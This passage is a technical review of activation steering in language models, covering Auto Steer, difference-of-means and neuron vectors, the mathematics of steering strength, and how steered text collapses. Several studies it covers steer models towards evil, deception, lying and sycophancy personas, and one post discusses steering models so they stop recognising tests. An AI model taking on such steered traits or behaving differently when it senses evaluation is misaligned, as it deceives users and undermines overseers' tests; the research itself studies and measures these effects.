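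In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 14 requests, such as to be funny, concise, empathetic, technical, persuasive or misleading, and combined each with 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The model had to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer, which gave the judge text to assess. They asked each question under four conditions: no request, the request added to the prompt, Auto Steer alone, and both.

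GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers for behaviour and coherence. To score behaviour, it first broke each request down into criteria worth five points in total. For persuasiveness, these were a clear argument (two points), an appeal to the audience (two) and confidence (one). It then rated every answer from 1, where the behaviour is absent, to 5, where it is fully present. It rated coherence on a separate scale from 1, for answers such as random words, to 5, for text that is completely clear and well organised. A coherence score of 2 means that some relevant ideas are recognisable but the answer's purpose may not be.

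| | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.33 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: MMLU accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.10 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: MMLU accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than the prompt did, but it badly damaged both models' answers. The averages combine very different cases. Exam answers are already professional and analytical without any request, so steering could add little. Humour and empathy were almost absent at first, and Auto Steer raised their scores to between 4 and 5 in most cases, but steering for them also did some of the worst damage. Steering the 8B model to be educational and accessible reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing among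 four options.

Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect formatting failures rather than lost knowledge, though the result is much the same for a user. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark its choice in the required format, which happened mostly in incoherent answers.

Accuracy may have fallen because of the steering itself, or because any method that made exam answers funny would also make them worse. The researchers think the steering caused the loss, because prompting for the same behaviours left accuracy intact. That argument is weaker than it looks, since the prompt barely changed the behaviour, by 0.2 points in the 8B model and hardly at all in the 70B model. Combining prompting with Auto Steer provides better evidence. In the 8B model, the combination produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone but reduced accuracy less, so the behaviour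 can't account for all of the loss.

The weak effect of the prompt also suggests that a more carefully written one could have matched Auto Steer on behaviour. The researchers tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and they acknowledge that a lower setting might have kept most of the behaviour with fewer side effects. The study is therefore a fair test of the product as a customer would first use it, but it doesn't establish how well feature steering works when tuned, as it is in AxBench.

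### Dispositions and roles

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, went back to differences of means and compared them with prompts on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were short role instructions that began with "You are". GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the target trait, with these averages for four of the five kinds of behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
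|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social roles, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on dispositions but did much worse than prompting on roles that depend on knowledge. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift how a model talks but can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life unless the context already brings them up. This is plausible, because a name in a prompt is a token that later layers can use to look up many separate facts, while a steering vector adds the same direction everywhere. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, though, and another layer might have worked better for the roles. On style, the fifth kind, steering handled double spacing well but often did worse than prompting on capital letters.

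Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question fell from around 80 to 44.0. These averages make steering look worse than it would be in careful use, because they pool trials with coefficients from 1 to 20. Quality approached zero at the top of that range, which an operator would never choose. Because of this pooling, the high trait scores and the low coherence scores may not describe the same answers. A personality score of 90.8 is hard to reconcile with an average over text that had mostly broken down.

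### Mixing steering and prompting

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found that steering performed considerably better in their summarisation study, *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They used differences of means to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They reported results at each of 11 coefficients from −5 to 5, so readers can compare prompting with both moderate and excessive steering. They chose the steering layers by rule of thumb.

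In the smallest Llama model, a prompt for optimism raised the sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at α = 1 and to 0.79 at α = 2. In larger models, prompting became about as strong as steering. AxBench also found that prompting improved the most with model size. Prompts had almost no effect on text quality at any model size.

As the coefficient rose above about 2, the models first invented facts in the summaries that suited the target, such as happy events the article didn't mention, and then began to repeat words associated with the vector. Invented facts, like semantic drift, are easy to miss. Unlike the other three properties, toxicity hardly appeared with steering alone until the coefficient was high enough to ruin the text, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it.

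Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control and, at moderate coefficients, the best trade-off between control and quality. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus a coefficient of 0.5 shifted sentiment by about 0.5, while steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 for a similar shift. The advantage comes from using a smaller coefficient. At large coefficients, the combination reduced quality more than steering alone did.

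This may explain why adding a prompt to Auto Steer was less successful. Sprejer and colleagues kept Auto Steer at its default strength when they added the prompt, so they didn't use the prompt to reduce the amount of steering. An operator who wants to combine the methods should probably write the prompt first and then look for the smallest steering coefficient that produces the rest of the desired effect.

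### Steering with single neurons

The poor results for sparse autoencoders could mean that their features are the wrong units. In November 2026, two groups argued for going back to the model's own neurons. A neuron is one element of a feed-forward step. It calculates a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Each neuron's output vector can therefore be used as a steering vector without training or labeled examples.

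Researchers had largely given up on neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise conclude that neurons have short, predictable descriptions. These researchers work at Goodfire, which had built Auto Steer on sparse autoencoder features.

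*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons' output vectors as steering vectors in models with public weights. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them, automatic descriptions and a readout of what each neuron contributes to the output. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

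This makes steering easier to use as a research tool, because researchers don't have to train a dictionary of features. It also fits the evidence from AxBench that what activates a direction is a poor predictor of what the direction will do, since a neuron's output vector is by definition something the model itself adds to the residual stream. But the trained steering methods in AxBench scored between 0.03 and 0.54, compared with 0.89 for a prompt, so a neuron that matches a trained vector could still be much less effective than a written instruction.

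## Why a larger coefficient eventually breaks the output

In most studies that tried a range of coefficients, the target behaviour grew stronger at first as the coefficient increased, and then the text deteriorated. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of this pattern mathematically. For a simplified language model, they derive how the coefficient changes the probability of every token. For real transformers, they prove that the output depends less and less on the prompt as the coefficient grows without limit.

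### Steering multiplies probabilities

The simplified model has no layers between the steered activation and the output. Each prompt has its own activation h, which training can set to any value, and a fixed matrix W turns h into one logit per token. As in a real language model, softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A token's logit is therefore the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens after a given prompt.

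Because W acts linearly, adding αv to the activation adds α times Wv to the logits. The vector v is a difference of means, so for any token Wv is the average logit after the positive prompts minus the average logit after the negative prompts. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, this equals

M = (average log-probability after positive prompts) − (average log-probability after negative prompts)

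Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M the token's log-odds. A token with M = 1 is typically about 2.7 times as likely after a positive prompt as after a negative one, and a token with M = 0 is equally likely after both.

Steering adds αM to the logarithm of the token's probability p, which multiplies p by exp(αM). Dividing by the total removes the shared constants and gives the steered probability:

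p(α) = p · exp(αM) / Σ p′ · exp(αM′)

The sum runs over all tokens. The user's prompt affects only p. M comes from the prompts used to build the vector, so steering multiplies a given token's weight by the same factor whatever the user asks.

### An example with four words

Suppose a model steered towards joy can continue the prompt "The party was" with one of four words:

| Next word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
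|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| fun | 1 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| long | 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| dull | −1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At α = 1, the product for "fun" is 0.15 × 2.72 = 0.41. The four products add up to 1.45, so its new probability is 0.41 / 1.45 = 0.28.

"Fun" belongs to the target concept, yet at α = 3 it is less likely than without steering. The words compete for a total probability of 1, and "joyful" grows faster. As α increases, a token's probability changes at the rate

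p(α) × (M − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. In the example, the average M is 0.05 without steering, 0.74 at α = 1 and 1.46 at α = 2. "Fun" gains until the average reaches its own M of 1, which happens at α ≈ 1.3, and loses from then on.

The average of M always rises with α, because its rate of change is the variance of M, which cannot be negative. The probability of every token except those with the highest M therefore eventually falls. Words outside the concept have a lower M, so their probabilities peak earlier than those of words inside it. As α grows without limit, all the probability goes to the token with the highest M, or to several tokens if they tie.

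Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a useful range of α in which target words have become likely but a few words don't yet dominate. In the example, this range is around α = 1. It depends on the prompt, because the prompt determines the starting average. If a prompt already makes very joyful words likely, the average may exceed 1 before any steering, and then even a small positive α makes "fun" less likely.

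The formula also implies that the prompt has a fairly weak effect on when one word overtakes another. Without steering, "long" is 12 times as likely as "joyful", and "joyful" overtakes it at α ≈ 1.2. If the prompt made "long" 1,200 times as likely, "joyful" would still overtake it at α ≈ 3.5. The prompt's preference enters the formula only as a logarithm, whereas differences in M are multiplied by α. This may be one reason Fan and colleagues found that the useful range of α varied more between concepts than between prompts.

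### The S-shaped growth of the concept

The probability of "fun" rises and then falls as α increases, but the total probability of the two joyful words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. This total is 0.01 at α = −2, 0.05 at −1, 0.20 without steering, and 0.54, 0.86 and 0.97 at α = 1, 2 and 3.

Let F be the total probability of the concept's tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that log(F / (1 − F)) grows at a rate equal to the average M of the tokens inside the concept minus the average M of those outside. In the example it grows by 1.5, 1.7 and 1.8 over the three steps, which is close to a straight line. A straight line on this scale is an S-curve in probability, so F changes slowly near 0, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 1.

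Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, had already observed this shape when they steered Llama 2 and Mistral models towards concepts such as truthfulness and humour. They fitted it with the function tanh(α), which is also an S-curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reached the same shape by another route. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept. Steering adds a constant multiple of α to the logarithm of the odds, and examples of the behaviour in the prompt add evidence on the same scale:

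log(F / (1 − F)) = aα + b + evidence from the examples

Here a and b are fitted constants. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, and up to 128 example answers in the prompt. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour at coefficients they had left out of the fit. Because the formula is a sum, a coefficient that did little at the start of a long conversation may suddenly change most answers if the conversation has brought the model close to the steep part of the curve.

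As the target concept becomes more probable, other concepts disappear. By the limit formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the probability of a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M falls to zero as α becomes very large in either direction. (The text below their theorem describes a return to the unsteered value, but the formula and its proof give zero.) Garreau (2026), in *Towards understanding steering strength*, a talk on the same work, describes the curve for such a concept as a bump. Steering towards joy removes gloomy words, but at a large enough α it also removes words about the user's topic, such as parties or tax.

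### The cost to ordinary prediction

Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts text. For each token of the text, take the probability that the model gave to it, and average the negative logarithms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the simplified model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly, then for small α

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

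The variance is over the tokens that could follow a prompt, averaged over all prompts. In the four-word example, the variance is 0.5475, so the formula gives an increase of 0.068 nats at α = 0.5, compared with an exact increase of 0.074 nats. The formula becomes less accurate as α grows. At α = 2, it gives 1.10 nats, compared with an exact increase of 1.40 nats.

The formula has no term proportional to α because, for a perfectly trained model, the slope of the cross-entropy is zero at α = 0. The slope is the average M under the steered model minus the average M in the data, and the two averages are equal when the unsteered model matches the data. A small coefficient therefore does little damage. Halving it cuts the damage to about a quarter but the concept's gain in log-odds only to about half, which is a further reason to combine a prompt with a small coefficient.

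Von Rütte and colleagues also found that cross-entropy grows approximately quadratically with the coefficient. They measured perplexity, whose logarithm is the cross-entropy, on 128 good conversations. The quadratic fit accounted for most of the variation up to a perplexity of 2,000, or 7.6 nats, so the approximation worked in their experiments well beyond the tiny coefficients that the theorem covers. In the simplified model, however, the growth eventually becomes linear, at 1.95 nats per unit of α in the example. In a real transformer, the cross-entropy eventually stops growing because of a component that the simplified model leaves out.

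### How the prompt loses its influence

That component is normalisation. Before each attention and feed-forward step, a transformer copies the residual stream and rescales the copy to a standard length. It does this once more before turning the final activation into logits. A common version divides the activation by its length, then multiplies each number by a constant learned in training.

After steering at some layer, the final residual stream is a sum of three parts:

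h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the activation at the steered layer before steering, αv is the scaled steering vector, and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Those layers take only normalised copies as input, so the input has about the same length however large α is, and there is a fixed limit to how much they can add. As α increases, only αv keeps growing. The final normalisation divides the whole sum by its length, which shrinks the contributions of h and R(α) towards zero and leaves only the direction of v. The logits therefore approach those that W gives for the normalised steering vector on its own.

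The invented cheerfulness vector (2, 1) can illustrate this for two prompts, leaving out R(α) for simplicity. The table shows their activations after steering and division by length:

| α | Prompt with activation (4, 3) | Prompt with activation (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.16, 0.99) |
| 4 | (0.86, 0.50) | (0.67, 0.74) |
| 100 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.88, 0.47) |

Without steering, later layers can easily distinguish the two prompts. At α = 100, the activations for both prompts point in almost the same direction as the steering vector, (0.89, 0.45), and retain little information about either prompt.

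Semantic drift is the gradual version of this. At a moderate α, a substantial part of the final activation still comes from the prompt, and the answer mixes the user's subject with the content of the vector. As α grows, the prompt's share shrinks, and in the large-α limit the vector alone determines the output. How close a model is to the limit depends on the relative strength of the push, not on α alone. A vector added at a middle layer also has to outweigh what the later layers add, so the relative strength at the steered layer somewhat overstates how close the output is to the limit.

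The limit also explains why the text becomes unusable. If steering continues throughout the answer, neither the prompt nor the model's own previous words affect the next token, so every token comes from the same probability distribution. A model that always chooses the most likely token would repeat it forever, while one that samples would produce unconnected words. In practice, collapse takes several forms, most of which begin long before this limit.

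Results from Bigelow and colleagues fit this account. Their S-curve held for coefficients between −3 and 3 on three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. At larger coefficients, up to 10 in either direction, the probability of the answer that matched the persona moved back towards 0.5, even when the prompt contained very many examples. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model whose answer no longer depends on the question would score exactly 0.5. The experiment shows that a large enough coefficient can override a long, consistent prompt, but it doesn't prove that the probability moved towards 0.5 because the answers stopped depending on the question.

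### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models: a one-layer GPT they trained themselves, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. They computed most of their vectors by taking the mean activation over 500 passages that expressed the concept and subtracting the mean over 500 passages that the model had produced from an empty prompt.

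For the probabilities of single tokens, they followed the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these rose and then fell, while a few kept growing. In middle and late layers, the tokens that dominated at α = 200 mostly related to the concept:

| Concept | Some of the most likely next tokens at α = 200 |
|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, laughter |
| Evil | murderous, terror, destruction |
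| Mathematics | algebra, geometric, Pythagorean |
| Medicine | cardiovascular, clinical, patients |
| Lying | absurd, thieves, truth |

These are some of the whole words among the ten most likely tokens. The rise and fall also appeared in early layers, but fewer of the tokens were related to the concept.

The simplified model also predicts that the tokens with the highest M should become the most probable, but this more detailed prediction failed in part. It was generally true when the researchers steered the last layer, after which only normalisation and the conversion to logits remain, but not when they steered intermediate layers, where steering usually takes place. At those layers, the theory describes the shape of the curves but does not reliably identify the most probable tokens.

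To measure the concept as a whole, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every coefficient and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. Most of the curves of concept presence against coefficient were S-shaped. Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and the results were less regular for Llama 2 and for early layers. In some cases, the most likely token at a particular coefficient was a hyphen or a full stop instead of a word related to the concept. The text then degenerated into punctuation, and the measured presence of the concept dropped before rising again.

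Other irregularities came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early peak. Stricter instructions with examples removed most of that peak. Under the original instructions, the judge also counted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. The S-curve therefore measures whether the concept is present and can approach 1 while the text is useless. Fan and colleagues counted only usable answers as successes, so their curve fell again at large α.

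The predictions about cross-entropy were the most accurate. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large coefficients of either sign. MMLU scores also fell as the coefficient of the evil vector increased.

### Damage in the layers after the push

In the simplified model, steering damages the output only by changing which words are likely, because there are no later layers that could malfunction. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage mainly to such a malfunction. It argues that activations gather in a limited region of activation space during training, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering pushes it out of that region. The paper calls this loss of reliability validity decay.

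Xu and colleagues measured a model's preference for a concept separately from the quality of its text, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one positive and one negative. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures preference. Their sum measures utility, because a model that can still write sensible replies of both kinds should give both answers a reasonable probability. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logarithm of the ratio first changed linearly with the coefficient, then curved, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest when the coefficient was near zero and fell in both directions. The researchers found the same patterns when they scaled up changes to the weights instead of a steering vector.

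Xu and colleagues then fitted formulas in which a decay factor D(α) reduces both quantities:

preference = (aα + c) · D(α) + b

utility = c′ · D(α) + b′

Most of the fits explained more than 95% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it seems. The decay factor alone has six adjustable constants, three for each sign of α, so the formula can fit many smooth curves. The fit also doesn't use any measurement of how far the activations have moved from their usual region. And normalisation alone would make both curves level off, because the logits approach fixed values at large α.

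The two explanations are compatible, and both kinds of damage probably occur. Reweighting explains fluent text that has drifted to the wrong subject. Validity decay could explain errors unrelated to the concept, such as the hyphens and full stops, which reweighting towards joy or evil would not be expected to produce. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare pushes of the same length, some that stay inside the usual region and some that leave it.

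### Perfect training and separate vocabularies

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from their cross-entropy theorem that steering always hurts a model's overall performance. This conclusion assumes perfect training. A model that exactly reproduces the probabilities in the data already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on that data, so any change to its predictions makes them worse, whether it comes from steering, fine-tuning or an added instruction. The theorem's contribution is to quantify how much steering hurts performance.

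If the model is imperfect, the slope at α = 0 need not be zero. Suppose that in real text "joyful" follows "The party was" with probability 0.10 and "long" with 0.55, while the model predicts 0.05 and 0.60. The average M is 0.15 in the data and 0.05 in the model, so the cross-entropy initially falls as α increases. At α ≈ 0.18 it is about 0.009 nats lower than without steering, but by α = 0.5 it is 0.024 nats higher. A small coefficient can therefore improve the predictions of a model that underuses a concept, although a larger one still makes them worse.

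The tests on real models don't exclude such small gains. In Garreau's plots, α runs from −100 to 100 and the cross-entropy rises by many nats, so a dip of a hundredth of a nat near zero would be invisible. Cross-entropy on general web text is also a poor measure of performance on any one task, because a vector could make a model worse at predicting web pages but better at the operator's task.

The second major assumption is that every concept is a separate set of tokens, and that each prompt contains tokens from only one concept. This suits the paper's illustration, where the concepts are lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters, but it fits poorly with the behaviours that matter most for safety. A flattering review and an honest one can use nearly the same words, and a lie may differ from the truth by a single date. Whether a word belongs to such a target behaviour depends on the sentence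 around it, so no fixed M can describe the behaviour. For example, the tokens for lying include "truth" and "thieves", which are words about dishonesty, and making them more likely doesn't make a model state falsehoods. The proofs would still work without separate sets if M were positive for exactly the tokens that belong to the target, but that condition also requires a list of such tokens.

The theorems' formulas also describe only one token after a fixed prompt, so they don't cover how the effect of steering accumulates over a real answer. As the steered text gets longer, the probabilities p shift towards the concept, and an α that is harmless for the first word may be too large after a few hundred.

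For a real transformer, the mathematics describes what happens as the coefficient α grows without bound, but doesn't give the value at which the output starts to break. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding that value by experiment, for example by looking for the α at which a few tokens take most of the probability. An operator would then search below it for the strongest effect that keeps the rise in cross-entropy under a chosen threshold. Because the best α differs between prompts, they also see a case for methods that adjust α for each prompt.

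## How steered text collapses, and methods that limit the push

The mathematics of steering strength predicts that a large enough coefficient overrides the prompt, but it does not predict the strength at which a real model's text collapses or what the collapsed text looks like. In experiments, the text can collapse suddenly, at a strength that depends on the model, the behaviour and the sign of the coefficient. Most proposed remedies steer fewer tokens, steer each token less strongly, or move the activation along a different path.

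### Repetition and truncation

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B, steered with CAA for seven behaviours relevant to alignment. It divides the failures into repetition collapse, where the model writes the same word or phrase over and over, and truncation collapse, where it stops before finishing its answer. It sets a numerical criterion for each type.

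Repetition is easy to detect automatically. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026), a study of steering with single neurons, measures it by dividing the number of distinct adjacent word pairs in a text by the total number of adjacent pairs. "The sea the sea the sea the sea" has seven pairs but only two distinct ones, a ratio of 0.29, while an ordinary sentence of that length usually has a ratio of 1. Truncation needs a separate check, because a short answer may not repeat anything.

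In Llama 3.1 8B, collapse could set in abruptly. One likely reason is that once steering makes the model repeat a phrase, that repetition in the context makes further repetition more likely, even though the steering coefficient α stays the same. A small increase in α can therefore make a whole answer unusable.

Some behaviours were more prone to collapse than others, and the risk also differed between adding and subtracting the vector. The theory of steering strength suggests a possible explanation. The marker that ends an answer has its own log-odds M, like any other token. If M is positive, adding the vector makes the model stop sooner, and subtracting it makes the model continue for longer.

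*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry between Chinese and English. Across 20 combinations of model and direction, strong steering in the late layers sharply increased repetition. In 19 of them, it also lowered next-token entropy, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. In Qwen 3.5 2B, steering from Chinese to English produced both effects, but steering from English to Chinese could make the text highly repetitive without the same drop in entropy. A monitor that tracks only entropy might miss that case. A check of the output language would miss both cases, because repetitive text can still be in the target language.

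### Which tokens can take a push

*Generation Collapse* proposes steering only the early tokens of an answer, which reduced collapse while keeping steering effective. This probably works because the opening sets the tone. After a flattering first sentence, for example, a model tends to keep flattering without further steering, so it can write the rest with undisturbed activations. If so, the method should work better for tone than for behaviours that first appear late in an answer.

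The position of the steered tokens matters as well as their number. For *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, the researchers chose a maximum steering factor for each position, using the appearance of corrupted text as the sign that steering had reached a critical strength:

| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 50 | 80 |
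| Every token of the answer | 50 | 80 |
| Every token of the prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Every token of both | 3 | 3 |

The limit was 10 to 16 times higher when steering the whole answer than when steering the whole prompt. This is probably because each new token attends to the prompt, so a disturbed prompt affects everything the model writes. Steering only the last prompt token leaves the other prompt tokens intact.

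### Amplifying and suppressing a persona

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) compared adding and subtracting difference-of-means vectors for six personas in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Three personas were relevant to safety (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), and three concerned personality (humorous, passionate and helpless). The researchers made each vector from answers to 20 questions under system prompts that encouraged or suppressed the trait, then used it to steer answers to 20 new questions. GPT-4.1 mini rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

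Amplifying and suppressing a trait both eventually damaged the text, but amplification did so at a smaller coefficient and more steeply. This held for all six personas in both models. Izawa and colleagues explain that suppression moves a model towards its usual neutral manner, while amplification moves it towards text it would rarely write. The coherence rating may exaggerate the difference because it also penalises invented facts and confusion, so a fluent answer from the hallucinating persona would lose points for the inventions the vector was meant to produce. Still, the result is encouraging for safety uses that try to remove a trait.

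Standard benchmarks did not detect most of the damage. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at coefficients where coherence had broken down. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at smaller coefficients. The researchers also measured perplexity by feeding the steered text back into the unsteered model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity worsened about equally in both steering directions, but coherence did not. Perplexity can also be low during a collapse, because a phrase that has already appeared ten times is easy to predict.

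Sprejer and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy fell steeply under Auto Steer in a test that required the model to write out its reasoning. Whether a benchmark detects damage may therefore depend on how much text the model has to write. An operator who plans to steer long answers should evaluate the model on outputs of that length.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the damage to steering in the residual stream, where a difference of means captures much besides the persona. They looked for where the persona enters the stream. The direction of the persona vector changed sharply after the attention step of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then stayed stable. An attention step adds up the outputs of several heads, each of which brings in information separately. In each model, three heads contributed much more than the others, and they were the same three for every persona.

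Steering only those three heads amplified the personas with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. The researchers compared the best coherence available at each level of the trait, so a weaker push alone can't explain the improvement. But the method requires finding the right heads in each model.

### How thresholds differ between models

In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards and away from sycophancy, using the same ten coefficients, from −6 to 30, for each model. They scaled each vector to length 1 and added it at three neighbouring layers. Mistral 7B's output collapsed at both −6 and 6, so the largest usable positive coefficient tested was 2.5. Llama 3.1 8B's output was usable at 6 but collapsed at 20. Qwen2.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini still produced usable output at 28, although many of Phi's answers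 at high coefficients reached the length limit.

A safe coefficient is useful only if it also changes the behaviour. The researchers used three language models as judges. At the largest usable coefficient, sycophancy on factual questions rose significantly according to all three judges in Phi and Mistral and two in Qwen, but not significantly in Llama. The researchers tested no coefficients between 6 and 20 on Llama, so a useful one may exist in that range. Negative coefficients, used to steer away from sycophancy, produced no significant reduction in any of 600 comparisons with no steering, after correction for the number of tests.

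These coefficients are absolute lengths, so part of the gap between models may simply reflect longer residual streams in some of them. Liu's single-neuron study removes this difference by measuring each push in relative strength, η. A neuron's output vector is usually almost at right angles to the residual stream. Adding it turns the stream towards the vector, and the cosine of the angle between them becomes

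cosine = η / √(1 + η²)

At η = 1, the stream has turned by 45° and the cosine is 0.71. This formula matched measurements in six model architectures to two decimal places. Liu proposes that the cosine has two thresholds, one at which the behaviour flips and another at which the text collapses. A neuron can control the behaviour only if the behaviour flips before the text collapses.

| Event | Cosine | η |
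|---|---|---|
| Model switches from English to Chinese, or from adding to multiplying | about 0.3 | about 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 2B starts calling every simple sum impossible | about 0.6 | about 0.75 |
| Text collapses in the Qwen and Llama families | 0.81 to 0.86 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Text collapses in Gemma | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Qwen and Llama change language at a steering strength well below the one that makes their text collapse. Gemma's text collapses at about the strength that other models need just to change language. Liu links this to Gemma's residual stream, where activations lie almost entirely along one direction. If that direction is much the same for every prompt, the part of the activation that distinguishes one prompt from another is far shorter than the whole activation. A push 0.31 times as long as the whole activation could then overwhelm that part.

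Liu also tried to predict the thresholds before steering, and tested the predictions on 15 held-out neurons. The predicted collapse point differed from the measured cosine by 0.14 on average. The theory correctly predicted whether a neuron would give usable control for 11 of the 15, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 10. It therefore predicts when text will collapse better than it predicts whether steering will work. The collapse point also comes too late to serve as a safety limit, because it is measured by counting repeated word pairs, which doesn't detect semantic drift.

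### Do larger models leave less room?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a LessWrong post, argues that the usable range of coefficients will shrink as models improve and may eventually disappear. A capable model would recover from weak steering and lose its abilities under strong steering. The author is particularly worried about plans to use steering to stop models from recognising tests.

The evidence for a shrinking range is a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models, which the author had Claude carry out. The vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence stating what kind of bird a caracara is. The models answered "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon) at different steering strengths, and the experiment recorded how often the answer contained "owl". It measured damage with five simple Python problems. The smaller models had a range of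 strengths at which they gave the wrong answer and could still program. The larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions, one on geography and one on planets, produced the same pattern in the three smaller models.

This experiment is far too small to establish a trend. Each vector came from a single pair of words, and one mistake on the programming test changes the score by 20 percentage points. The experiment also had an unusual target, a specific false fact. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers, with more redundancy, which would make a false fact harder to impose than a change of tone or attitude. All the models belong to the Gemma family, which Liu found collapsed at about a fifth of the strength that Qwen and Llama tolerated.

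Auto Steer showed the opposite trend with size. At its default strength, it raised the requested behaviour by a similar amount in Llama's 8B and 70B models, but the 70B model lost less than half as much coherence. The Gemma experiment justifies a proper test with many vectors and several model families, but it is too little evidence to expect steering to fail soon.

There is some independent evidence that larger models recover more often. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to steer models away from their task. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering continued. Smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models did this less often. But even the 70B model did so only 3.8% of the time, too rarely to be much of an obstacle to an operator today.

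### Adapting the push to the input

Adding the same αv everywhere applies the same push whether or not an activation already shows the behaviour. One group of methods instead sets the strength separately for each input. In-distribution steering uses the largest push that keeps the activation similar to ordinary ones. In the invented cheerfulness example, no training activation had a first number above 7 or a second above 5. With the vector (2, 1), the largest α that stays within these limits is 1.5 for a prompt at (4, 3) and 0.5 for an already cheerful prompt at (6, 4).

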